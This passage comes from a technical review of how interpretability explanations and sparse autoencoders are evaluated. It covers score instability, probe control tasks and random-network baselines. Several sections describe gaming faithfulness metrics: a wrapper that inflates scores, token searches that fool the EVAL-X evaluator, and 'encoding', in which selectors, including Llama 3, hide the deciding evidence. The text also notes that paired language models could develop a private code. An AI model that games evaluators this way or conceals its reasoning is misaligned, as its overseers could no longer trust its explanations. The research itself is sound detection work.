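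They tested four ways of scoring. Simulation compares predicted activations with real ones. Detection tests whether a language model can use the description to pick out texts that activate the feature, and fuzzing does the same for individual tokens. Purity measures whether high activations occur only with the described concept. For each, van der Ben and colleagues calculated the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value near 1 means that features keep their scores when the choice changes, and a value near or below 0 means that the scores reveal no stable differences. These are the results for Pythia 160M:

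| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The scores mostly stayed the same after rewording but not after a new draw of examples. For simulation on Pythia, the draw alone accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in scores, and the SAE design for less than 7 per cent. Across both language models and all four scoring methods, the SAE design never accounted for more than 11 per cent, and always for less than the four choices together.

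Some variation between collections of texts is legitimate, because a feature for computer code should score differently on code than on encyclopedia articles. Such differences in content cannot explain the effect of a new draw from the same collection, or the poor agreement between two similar collections of web text. The study used one scoring model, one layer of each language model and at most 267 features per condition, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

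This instability doesn't show up in average scores. On Pythia, mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of texts, even though the scores of individual features rose and fell. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten from another about as much as expected by chance. A researcher who picks the highest-scoring features from a single run is therefore largely picking features that were lucky in the examples drawn, and much of their advantage would disappear on a second run of the same metric.

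Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws before comparing SAEs. They suggest treating scores as unreliable if stable differences between features account for less than half of the variation. They also suggest treating a list of top features with caution if its overlap between draws is less than twice that expected by chance. Scores that pass are consistent enough to compare, but may still measure something other than how well the descriptions fit the features.

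## High scores obtained without a better explanation

Scores can be perfectly consistent and still be high for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Researchers have shown this by constructing cases that score well although the explanation is no better than before. One such counterexample refutes the claim that a high score guarantees a good explanation. Only cases that arise naturally can show how often high scores mislead, or whether LIME or a beam search gets its scores in the same way on an ordinary network.

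### A wrapper that raises the scores

In 2023 Hsia and colleagues built a counterexample for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Both metrics run the network on texts with missing words, which are easy to tell apart from full texts. Hsia and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a case detector, to recognize which kind it has received and, if words are missing, which label the explanation was for. A wrapper around the original classifier then uses the detector's answer:

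- For an ordinary text, it returns the original network's output.
- For a text that contains only the highlighted words, it gives the explained label a confidence of 1.
- For a text that lacks the highlighted words, it gives that label a confidence of 0.

On ordinary texts, the predictions and the highlighted words stay the same. The scores change dramatically, as these results for movie reviews show. The explanation is always the top 10 per cent of tokens:

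| Explanation | Comprehensiveness: original | Comprehensiveness: wrapped | Sufficiency (lower is better): original | Sufficiency (lower is better): wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

Random highlights with the wrapper scored higher on comprehensiveness than any real method without it. The paper reports the same figures for random highlights on BoolQ, so one of the two rows may be a copying error, but the real methods gained about as much on both datasets.

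The two metrics have a joint limit. Let $c$ be the confidence on the full text $x$, $e$ the highlighted words and $x\setminus e$ the rest. Comprehensiveness is $c-f(x\setminus e)$ and sufficiency is $c-f(e)$, so

$$\text{comprehensiveness}-\text{sufficiency}=f(e)-f(x\setminus e)\le 1$$

The wrapper reaches the limit whenever the detector is right. On BoolQ with LIME, the detector was right 99.8 per cent of the time and the difference was 1.00. On movie reviews, it was right 85 to 94 per cent of the time and the difference was between 0.74 and 0.82.

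The scores are correct in a narrow sense, since the wrapped network does lose confidence when the highlighted words are missing. But this behavior is unrelated to how the network classifies ordinary texts, which the explanation is supposed to describe. The wrapper also changes the network, whereas an ordinary search for the ranking that scores best does not. The result is therefore a stronger reason to avoid comparing scores between networks than to avoid searching for the best ranking on one network.

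### Explanations that encode the label

Systems that pair a selector with a predictor can score well on uninformative explanations without any wrapper, because the predictor receives only what the selector picks. Suppose the selector picks a period from every review it classifies as positive and a comma from every review it classifies as negative. The predictor soon learns that a period means "positive". It then matches the selector's accuracy using only the punctuation mark, so the mark appears to be a sufficient explanation. This problem is called encoding, because the selected text conveys the label without showing a reader the evidence for it.

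Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that training the two networks together favors this outcome. The usual training objective is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y\mid m(x,s))-\lambda R(s)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the selection, $m(x,s)$ is the input with the unselected features masked, and $R(s)$ is a penalty that grows with the number of features selected. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution never selects more than one feature. The selector computes the label by itself and selects the feature that serves as a code for that label.

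The method L2X came close to this solution on images of handwritten digits. Limited to a single pixel per image, it reached 96.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 97.8 per cent for a network that saw the whole image. A single pixel's value carries very little information about a digit, but its position can encode any of 784 messages, and only ten are needed, one for each digit.

Encoding can also hide only part of the evidence. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. An abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, makes a heart scan the most useful evidence, while a normal level makes a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can show the reader the right image without the troponin level that made it relevant, because the choice of image already reveals to the predictor whether the level was abnormal.

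### A separately trained evaluator

As a remedy, Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X, an evaluator trained separately from the selector. It learns to predict the label from inputs in which each feature has a 50 per cent chance of being masked. These training masks are random, so the evaluator cannot learn a code from their pattern and has to rely on the values of the visible features. A selection that only encodes the label should lead to poor predictions.

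EVAL-X was right only 11.4 per cent of the time when given the single pixels L2X selected, barely better than guessing among ten digits. Accuracy for INVASE, another jointly trained method, dropped from 93.1 to 50.3 per cent. But not every drop is due to encoding. Jethani and colleagues observed that INVASE had optimized poorly and selected much the same pixels for every digit.

They also built an explanation method, REAL-X, on the same principle. It trains a predictor on randomly masked inputs, then trains a selector to pick features from which that predictor does well. On the digits, EVAL-X was 86.7 per cent accurate with REAL-X's selections. This comparison favors REAL-X, because its selector is optimized against a predictor trained in the same way as the evaluator. Two radiologists also ranked four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the others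 had average ranks between 2.29 and 3.57. The radiologists judged whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

Hsia and colleagues found two ways to score well on EVAL-X using only the predicted label. They counted an explanation as undetected if the evaluator's accuracy was within 10 percentage points of the original network's accuracy, which was 92.5 per cent on movie reviews.

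One way to get a high score without a better explanation is to count how often each token appears in training reviews with each label, then highlight the tokens in the review being explained that are most typical of the predicted label. EVAL-X was 83.7 per cent accurate with ten tokens and 92.4 per cent accurate with a hundred. With one or five tokens, the method would have failed the test.

The other way to get a high score is to search the review for any token that makes EVAL-X output the predicted label. Someone with access to EVAL-X can match the network's accuracy with a single token per review. Hsia and colleagues also tried this without access. They trained four imitations of EVAL-X and used their votes to choose the tokens, and this method passed the test with 50 or more tokens.

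A word like "terrible" is evidence that a review is negative, so EVAL-X should predict the label from it. But the counting method doesn't use any information about how the network reached its prediction, so its high score can't be evidence about that. The token search is closer to an exploit, since it accepts any word that produces the desired response from the evaluator.

### A definition of encoding

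For several years researchers recognized encoding by example. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, gave it a formal definition. An explanation consists of a selection $v$, which says which features it shows, and their values $a$. Let $E_v$ be 1 if the method selects $v$ for this input and 0 otherwise. The explanation is encoding if, for some explanations that occur with positive probability, the label $y$ still depends on $E_v$ once the values are known:

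$$q(y\mid x_v=a,\,E_v=1)\ne q(y\mid x_v=a)$$

In other words, the fact that the method chose these features says something about the label that their values don't.

One example uses three fair coins, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1. If $c$ is 1, the label equals $a$ with probability 0.9, and if $c$ is 0, it equals $b$ with probability 0.9. Suppose an explanation shows only the relevant coin, $a$ or $b$. Someone who sees that $a$ is 1, without knowing why the method chose it, should give the label 1 a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 (if $c$ is 1) and 0.5 (if $c$ is 0). Someone who knows that the method shows $a$ only when $c$ is 1 should give it 0.9. The explanation is therefore encoding, because the choice of coin carries information about the label beyond the coin's value.

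Puli and colleagues score explanations by the average logarithm of the probability that an ideal EVAL-X gives to the true label, so values closer to 0 are better. The shown coin matches the label 90 per cent of the time, but EVAL-X gives that match a probability of only 0.7. The score is 0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3, or about −0.44. The same calculation for other explanations gives:

| What the explanation shows | Encoding? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
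|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ and the relevant coin | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the relevant coin | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always $a$ | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always $c$ | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The explanation that scores highest overall is not an encoding one, and Puli and colleagues prove that this is always true of EVAL-X. They call a metric with this property a weak detector. But if explanations may show only one coin, the encoding explanation scores highest. Such limits are common because short explanations are easier to read.

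A strong detector would rank every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does. Puli and colleagues propose STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}=\text{EVAL-X}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[I(E_v;\,y\mid x_v=a)\right]$$

The term $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing that the values were selected adds to the information they give about the label. It is about 0.10 for the encoding explanation, so the score falls to −2.48 with $\alpha=20$, the setting used in all the paper's experiments.

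Their proof shows that for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, some value of $\alpha$ is large enough to rank the non-encoding one higher. If an explanation encodes only slightly, that value may be above 20. A larger $\alpha$ also magnifies errors in the penalty, which researchers have to estimate with trained networks. Neither problem makes STRIPE-X worse than ROAR, an older test that removes the highlighted features, retrains a network on the rest and checks how badly it does. In the coin example, nothing left after removing the relevant coin predicts the label, so ROAR gives the encoding explanation the best possible score.

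### Are these examples contrived?

The wrapper is certainly contrived, because someone has to train a detector for the purpose, and the experiment gives no reason to think that ordinary training would produce one. Encoding, however, arose in L2X and INVASE during normal training. Puli and colleagues write that examples of encoding are "neither contrived nor unique", and they found it in two places where developers or users had tried to prevent it.

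One was REAL-X, which Puli and colleagues tested on images containing two pictures, each of a cat or dog, and a colored patch that determined which picture supplied the label. When they limited REAL-X to selecting one patch per image, it always chose the picture that supplied the label and left out the colored patch, just as the encoding explanation leaves out coin $c$. Training the predictor separately did not prevent this, because encoding was the best option available under that limit.

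The other was the language model Llama 3. Puli and colleagues gave it short texts such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "That is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They asked it for the sentiment about the movie and all the words it had used to choose its explanation. For more than 70 per cent of the texts, it listed the correct adjective but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78, whereas any non-encoding explanation scores at least −0.69 on this task.

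*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) adds later evidence from jointly trained systems. It studied tasks in which one feature, the switch, determines which other features matter. L2X and INVASE replace hidden features with zero, so the selector can hide the switch whenever it is on one side of its threshold, and the predictor can infer that side from the zero. The paper proves that a system can hide the switch without losing accuracy on at least as many inputs as have it on its more common side. In the paper's tests, the two sides were equally likely, so the switch could be hidden for half the inputs. INVASE identified it as important for about 51 per cent of inputs and L2X for about 58 per cent. REAL-X, this time free to choose how many features to show, always identified it.

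These tasks were still designed to contain a switch, and nobody knows how common such features are in real data. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, found signs of encoding in real beer reviews. In one positive review of a beer's appearance, the selector picked only a period. They call the example cherry-picked, so it shows that encoding can happen in ordinary text but not how often it does.

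Their broader evidence is harder to interpret. They trained a selector to pick about 10 per cent of each review without rewarding it for accuracy, and a predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews was only about 58 per cent accurate on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real evidence. But the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests it had partly memorized the training fragments.

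Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker to pick words from a review that would make the predictor choose the wrong label. It usually succeeded against a normally trained system. This doesn't prove encoding either, because a mixed review can contain real evidence for the wrong label. When they taught the predictor to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative, the attacks succeeded only about half the time. The selector's choices also overlapped more with words people had marked as evidence, raising the overlap score from 48.8 to 57.8 in the best case.

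The objection therefore shows that the wrapper does not describe ordinary networks, but it does not rule out encoding. Encoding is a known risk wherever one network learns to choose what another network sees, including pairs of language models, which could develop a private code. A beam search over rankings of a fixed network does not carry this risk, because the fixed network cannot learn a code.

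### Making hidden words part of training

One defense against encoding, used by Ellinson and colleagues, is to replace hidden features with values drawn at random from the data, so that no special value marks them as hidden. Their method identified the switch for 100 per cent of inputs in the median run, and for more than 99.4 per cent on average when the features were strongly correlated. The guarantee that nothing leaks holds only if the replacements fit the visible features. In practice the researchers draw each value independently, so a predictor could in principle learn to notice unlikely combinations.

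For word rankings, researchers can instead train the network on texts with missing words, as Hase and colleagues did with counterfactual training. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended this to any number of missing words. While fine-tuning RoBERTa, they left half of the texts in each batch intact and masked a random share of the tokens in the other half, from 0 to 100 per cent. On average across 16 datasets, the network did as well on ordinary texts as after normal fine-tuning, although it needed about twice as many passes through the data. Normally fine-tuned networks did worse on fully masked texts than always guessing the most common label, but the networks trained with masking did not.

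Another test checked whether the masked texts still looked unfamiliar to the network by comparing their activations with those from randomly masked validation texts. After training with masking, the test rarely flagged a difference, even when an explanation had chosen which words to mask. This is reassuring but not proof, because the test can miss differences. It also doesn't measure whether the network's answers make sense.

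Madsen and colleagues used beam search to find the word rankings that scored best on a network used to masked text. Their metric compares how fast performance falls when the top-ranked words are masked with how fast it falls when random words are masked. An explanation scores 100 per cent if masking the first words it ranks already reduces performance to the level of a fully masked text. On movie reviews from the dataset SST-2, beam search scored 187 per cent. The score could exceed 100 because masking the words that support a label, while keeping those that count against it, pushes the network towards the wrong answer. Even when a network is used to masks, an explanation can therefore score highly by misleading it as well as by depriving it of information.

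The August 2026 definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires such training. The developers of the language model Steerling-8B wrote the definition and built their model to meet it. During pretraining, they mask anywhere from none to all of the tokens in a text, and the model learns to restore them, so masked tokens are a normal part of its input.

This definition rules out scores that depend on a network's arbitrary response to unfamiliar fragments, but it would not necessarily rule out the wrapper. Hsia and colleagues trained their case detector on the same kinds of fragments that the metrics use, so an attribution that predicted the wrapped network's responses could still count as faithful. Training a network on masked texts makes its responses to them less arbitrary, but does not ensure that it processes them in the same way as full texts. Hsia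 and colleagues also criticize such remedies, saying there is still no positive argument for why the corrected scores are useful.

### Publishing the weaknesses of a metric

Gipiškis and Kurasova want each new metric to come with a form stating its gaming risk, assumptions and known failures. In their example, the known failures of the deletion score include the problem of redundant features. They suggest that conferences add the form to their existing reproducibility checklists, starting with small workshops.

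Such a form would help readers interpret a score, but it can only list weaknesses that somebody has found. Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X specifically to detect encoding in 2021, and Hsia and colleagues published ways around it in 2023. A metric's designers may be the people least likely to spot its flaws, so it also helps if others deliberately try to exploit it. Hsia and colleagues do not consider this cheating, because benchmarks are meant to inspire people to optimize a score. They compare it to privacy research, where critics found flaws in one formal definition after another before the field settled on differential privacy.

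## Comparisons with random labels, random networks and random dictionaries

A random baseline can reveal a weakness in a metric that nobody thought to look for. Researchers repeat the whole procedure, including any search or training, on random labels, a random network or random components. If the new score is close to the original, the original score is weak evidence of a discovery, because the method scores well even when there is nothing to find.

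In the earlier Bayesian example, a high score multiplied the odds by eight because its probability was 0.8 for the right ranking and 0.1 for a wrong one. A random baseline estimates the second probability. If seven random runs in ten reached the same score, the factor would be 0.8/0.7, or about 1.1. The meaning of "nothing to find" depends on what the researchers randomize, because random labels leave the network unchanged and a random network still receives real text.

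### Random labels for probes

A probe that tags words as nouns or verbs may read grammatical information from a network's activations, or it may just recognize each word and recall its usual tag. To measure how easily a probe can memorize words, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word appears. For example, "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. These tags follow no grammar, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag, and it has to guess for words that were not in its training data.

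They call this a control task, and define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives results, in per cent, for activations from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. In the second task, the probe has to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The random version attaches each word to itself or to the first or last word of the sentence.

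| Task and probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependencies, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On parts of speech, the two probes are almost equally accurate, but the one with a hidden layer is far better at learning arbitrary tags. It could therefore have reached its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real tags by memorizing words. This result doesn't prove that it did, and its accuracy would be much the same either way. Most of its capacity was also unnecessary. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose to 16.6 and accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

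Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2 per cent) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). On an untrained network that received ELMo's trained word vectors, the same probe was almost as accurate as on the second layer, at 96.3 per cent, but its selectivity was only 20.6. The second layer's advantage over the untrained network therefore shows mainly in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained network rely more on word identity, which is easier to recover from that network.

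They then used selectivity to choose probe settings, which turned the check into a target. A probe chosen this way will have high selectivity whatever it reads from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control-task accuracy also depends on the network being probed. Accuracy on random tags fell substantially for all three of its probing methods when it replaced the trained model with a random one. A network that makes words easy to identify therefore lowers the selectivity of any probe applied to it.

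### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, came to the opposite recommendation: always use the most accurate probe available, however complex. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing an activation $R$ reduces uncertainty about a label $T$:

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

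Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and $H(T\mid R)$ is what remains once the activation is known. Nobody can calculate the second term directly, but a probe $q$ gives an upper limit on it. The probe's average loss on new data, $H_q(T\mid R)$, equals the true remaining uncertainty plus a penalty for the probe's own errors. The penalty is never negative, so

$$I(T;R)\ge H(T)-H_q(T\mid R)$$

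No probe can extract information that isn't there, so on average every probe underestimates the total. A better probe has a smaller penalty, and its estimate is closer to the truth. Choosing a probe by its score therefore doesn't undermine this claim, provided the final score comes from text that wasn't used to train or select the probe. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each estimate, selected one on validation data and scored it on a separate test set.

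They also object to control tasks themselves. Many words are ambiguous, like "love", which can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives each word a single tag, so its ideal solution is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words. Selectivity therefore favors probes that are bad at memorizing, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language.

Their own baseline removes context instead of meaning. They compared activations from the language model BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector wherever it occurs. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23 bits and a probe on fastText to 0.39, so BERT's advantage was 0.16 bits, or 4.4 per cent of the original uncertainty. BERT did better on part of speech in only five of eleven languages. It did better on grammatical dependencies in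 all eleven, but never by more than about 12 per cent.

In Basque, BERT seemed to contain slightly less information than fastText. But Pimentel and colleagues assume that each BERT activation identifies its word. If so, the word's fastText vector could be looked up from the activation, and BERT must contain at least as much information as fastText. The probe on BERT had failed to extract all of it, even after a search over 50 models.

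If different sentences always produce different activations, BERT's activations for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. Even a perfect probe would therefore reveal only facts about language, not about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues accept this conclusion and recommend that researchers instead study how easy the information is to extract, which they call a separate and still undefined question.

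The two recommendations support different claims. The most accurate probe best estimates how much information the activations contain. Selectivity is a rough way to judge whether the network has put that information in a convenient form or the probe has had to convert it. Neither shows whether later layers use the information. Most readers of a probing result want to know what the network has done with its input, so selectivity is more relevant to them, even though the argument about information is mathematically sound.

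### Counting the probe's effort

Ease of extraction can be made precise as the length of a message. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send in as few bits as possible. In one of their two versions, the online code, she does so in stages:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe and a way to train it.
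2. Alice sends the first 0.1 per cent of the labels uncompressed.
3. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next portion. A label costs 1 bit if the probe gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 0.01 bits if the probability was 0.99.
4. They repeat step 3 with larger and larger portions until Bob has every label.

With $K$ possible labels and $S$ portions, the first of which contains $n_1$ labels, the total length is

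$$L=n_1\log_2 K+\sum_{j=2}^{S}\ \sum_{m\,\in\,\text{portion }j}\log_2\frac{1}{q_j(y_m\mid x_m)}$$

where $q_j$ is the probe trained on all the portions before portion $j$, and $q_j(y_m\mid x_m)$ is the probability it gives to the correct label $y_m$ when it sees the activation $x_m$. If the labels follow a simple rule, the probe learns it from a few examples and the remaining labels cost little. Random tags cost more, because the tag of each new word comes as a surprise.

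Voita and Titov repeated the control-task experiment on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 holds the word vectors before the model adds any context, and code lengths are in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: random tags | Code length: real tags | Code length: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
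| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet the random tags took 75 per cent more bits to send. Across ten probe settings, accuracy at layer 0 was higher on the random tags in eight, while code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The other version of the measure, which counts the probe's weights directly in the code length, removes unneeded neurons during training. It left 33 to 75 neurons in each hidden layer for real tags, and 137 to 481 for random ones.

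Code length also separated trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy did. When Voita and Titov replaced the weights above ELMo's word vectors with random matrices, accuracy on parts of speech at layer 1 fell only from 97.8 to 95.7 per cent, but the online code grew from 192,000 to 294,000 bits. On the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, however, the two versions of code length disagreed about layer 2. The version that includes the probe's weights was slightly shorter for the random network, while the online code was shorter for the trained one.

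This measure addresses the objection that a powerful probe can learn anything, because whatever the probe learns adds to the length. But it still measures how easily someone outside the network can extract a property, and the length depends on the kind of probe Alice and Bob agree to use.

Since 2025, researchers have continued to use control tasks but have not settled which probe is right. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives each distinct word in its part-of-speech data a random tag, as was done in 2019. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still presents selectivity as the baseline for probes and says high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". The evidence supports a weaker claim, because high selectivity only makes it less likely that the probe memorized individual words and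 doesn't address other explanations.

### Dictionaries trained on random networks

For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), researchers can randomize the network being explained. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of them:

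- one with all weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- one with the same replacement except for the trained vectors that represent each token
- the original model before any training
- a trained model that receives fresh random noise in place of each token, so that a word never looks the same twice.

A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge which highlighted tokens activated each feature. For the largest model, the trained network's scores overlapped with those of the three networks with random or untrained weights, while the noise version stayed near chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the trained and random networks. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results in the cases tested.

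The noise version keeps the trained weights but destroys the connection between a word and its activations, and the scores collapse. A random network preserves that connection, which helps explain its scores. If a feature responds only to the word "Paris", "responds to Paris" is a true description of it, whether or not the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as it should if features become more abstract. In random models it was usually lower and did not increase in this way.

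They offer two explanations for why SAEs work so well on random networks. Text may already consist of sparse features in superposition, and random weights may preserve that structure. Suppose an input is $x=Dz+\varepsilon$, where $z$ holds a few active features, the columns of $D$ are their directions and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z+W\varepsilon$$

which is again a combination of a few directions plus noise. The other explanation is that random networks create sparse structure of their own. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network, an SAE could reconstruct the output with fewer active features than the input needed. They leave open which explanation matters more.

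The result is also weaker in some settings. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest Pythia models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers found that description scores did distinguish trained networks from random ones. SAEs also found much more structure in trained chess-playing models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that many concepts in language are tied to rare words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* says that several interpretability researchers considered the findings valid but partly due to how the descriptions were produced.

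Heap and colleagues find that a high average description score does not show whether SAE features come from the network's training or from its input text. They do not conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead and kept the trained language model. They trained three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
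- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, an angle of about 37 degrees.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine when a feature responds are random. The SAE learns only the activation threshold and the decoder.

The main experiments used the language model Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 features, about 160 of them active at a time. Probing accuracy is for the one or five features most relevant to a concept, and causal editing is the RAVEL test of changing one fact without changing others. These are the averages over three seeds for one SAE design, BatchTopK:

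| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The paper's summary compares trained SAEs with the best baseline on each metric: 0.85 against 0.79 for explained variance, 0.90 against 0.87 for feature interpretability, 0.72 against 0.69 for probing and 0.72 against 0.73 for causal editing. No single baseline matches all four baseline scores. Those for explained variance and causal editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the one for probing comes from the frozen decoder.

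Calling these results a match also overstates the similarity. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-feature probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds per version, a test can easily miss a real difference, so the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons isn't evidence that the versions perform equally. The interpretability scores come from a single run.

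How informative a baseline is depends on which parts of the SAE the metric uses. Interpretability scores test whether a description predicts when a feature is active. Like probing, they use only the encoder's output, so freezing the decoder leaves the part that both metrics measure free to learn. Freezing the encoder is a harder test, and the trained SAE has a clearer lead over that baseline. The frozen encoder's probing accuracy was 0.638, where chance is 0.5, so its margin over chance was about 60 per cent of the trained SAE's. Only about 30 per cent of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

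A frozen encoder still does surprisingly well for a set of random detectors. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of features will correlate with any concept by chance. The test uses the best of them, much as Gao and colleagues' probing test takes the minimum over all coefficients. The activations also come from a trained model, so even a random detector responds to structure the model has learned.

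The causal editing score is the average of two parts: whether the intended fact changes and whether the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing fails the first part and passes the second, so it should score about 0.5. One frozen decoder on Llama explained none of the variance and was at chance in probing, but scored 0.485 for editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. In the later layer of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.52. Editing hardly worked there for any SAE, so the near tie between trained and random versions is little evidence of what the trained ones learned.

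### Does the soft-frozen decoder still learn?

In the middle layer of Gemma, where editing did work, the soft-frozen decoder did as well as the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues use a calculation to argue against the possibility that it still learned useful directions within its limit. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, and the probability that a random direction falls within the limit of a given feature is at most $e^{-2304\times0.8^2/2}$, or about $10^{-320}$. Even with 73,728 attempts, the soft-frozen decoder has essentially no chance of reaching that feature's exact direction.

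A direction can be useful without pointing exactly at a feature. The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions, which are almost perpendicular to any given feature. Training can turn one of them until its cosine similarity with the feature is 0.6 while its similarity with its starting direction is still 0.8, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. Unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

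When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to require a similarity of 0.95 with the starting point, explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691, one-feature probing from 0.659 to 0.637, and editing from 0.728 to 0.681. They take the small changes in probing and editing as a sign that these metrics are insensitive to what the SAE learned. But at this limit, a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.31 with a feature.

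The fully frozen decoder avoids the objection because its directions can't move. Its editing score was 0.554, not far above the 0.5 expected from doing nothing, and its explained variance was 0.570. The objection is therefore valid for these two metrics, where learned directions made a large difference. It matters less for probing, which doesn't use the directions.

Ordinary SAEs may also stay close to their starting points. After 5 per cent of training in one run, explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most directions had hardly changed. Korznikov and colleagues call this lazy training and suggest that the encoder mainly learns to choose well from a large random dictionary, though they do not claim to have confirmed this mechanism.

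Their conclusion became narrower. The first version of the paper, in February 2026, said that SAEs in their current state "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". A later version calls the findings a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The narrower conclusion fits the results better, because a tie may result from a poor metric as easily as from a poor dictionary. Chanin's audit also supports it, having found the SAEBench metrics worse at distinguishing between SAEs than researchers had assumed.

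Trained dictionaries do clearly better on some other tasks. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Makelov and colleagues used a few features to control how a model completes sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, and found in 2025 that a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained dictionaries.

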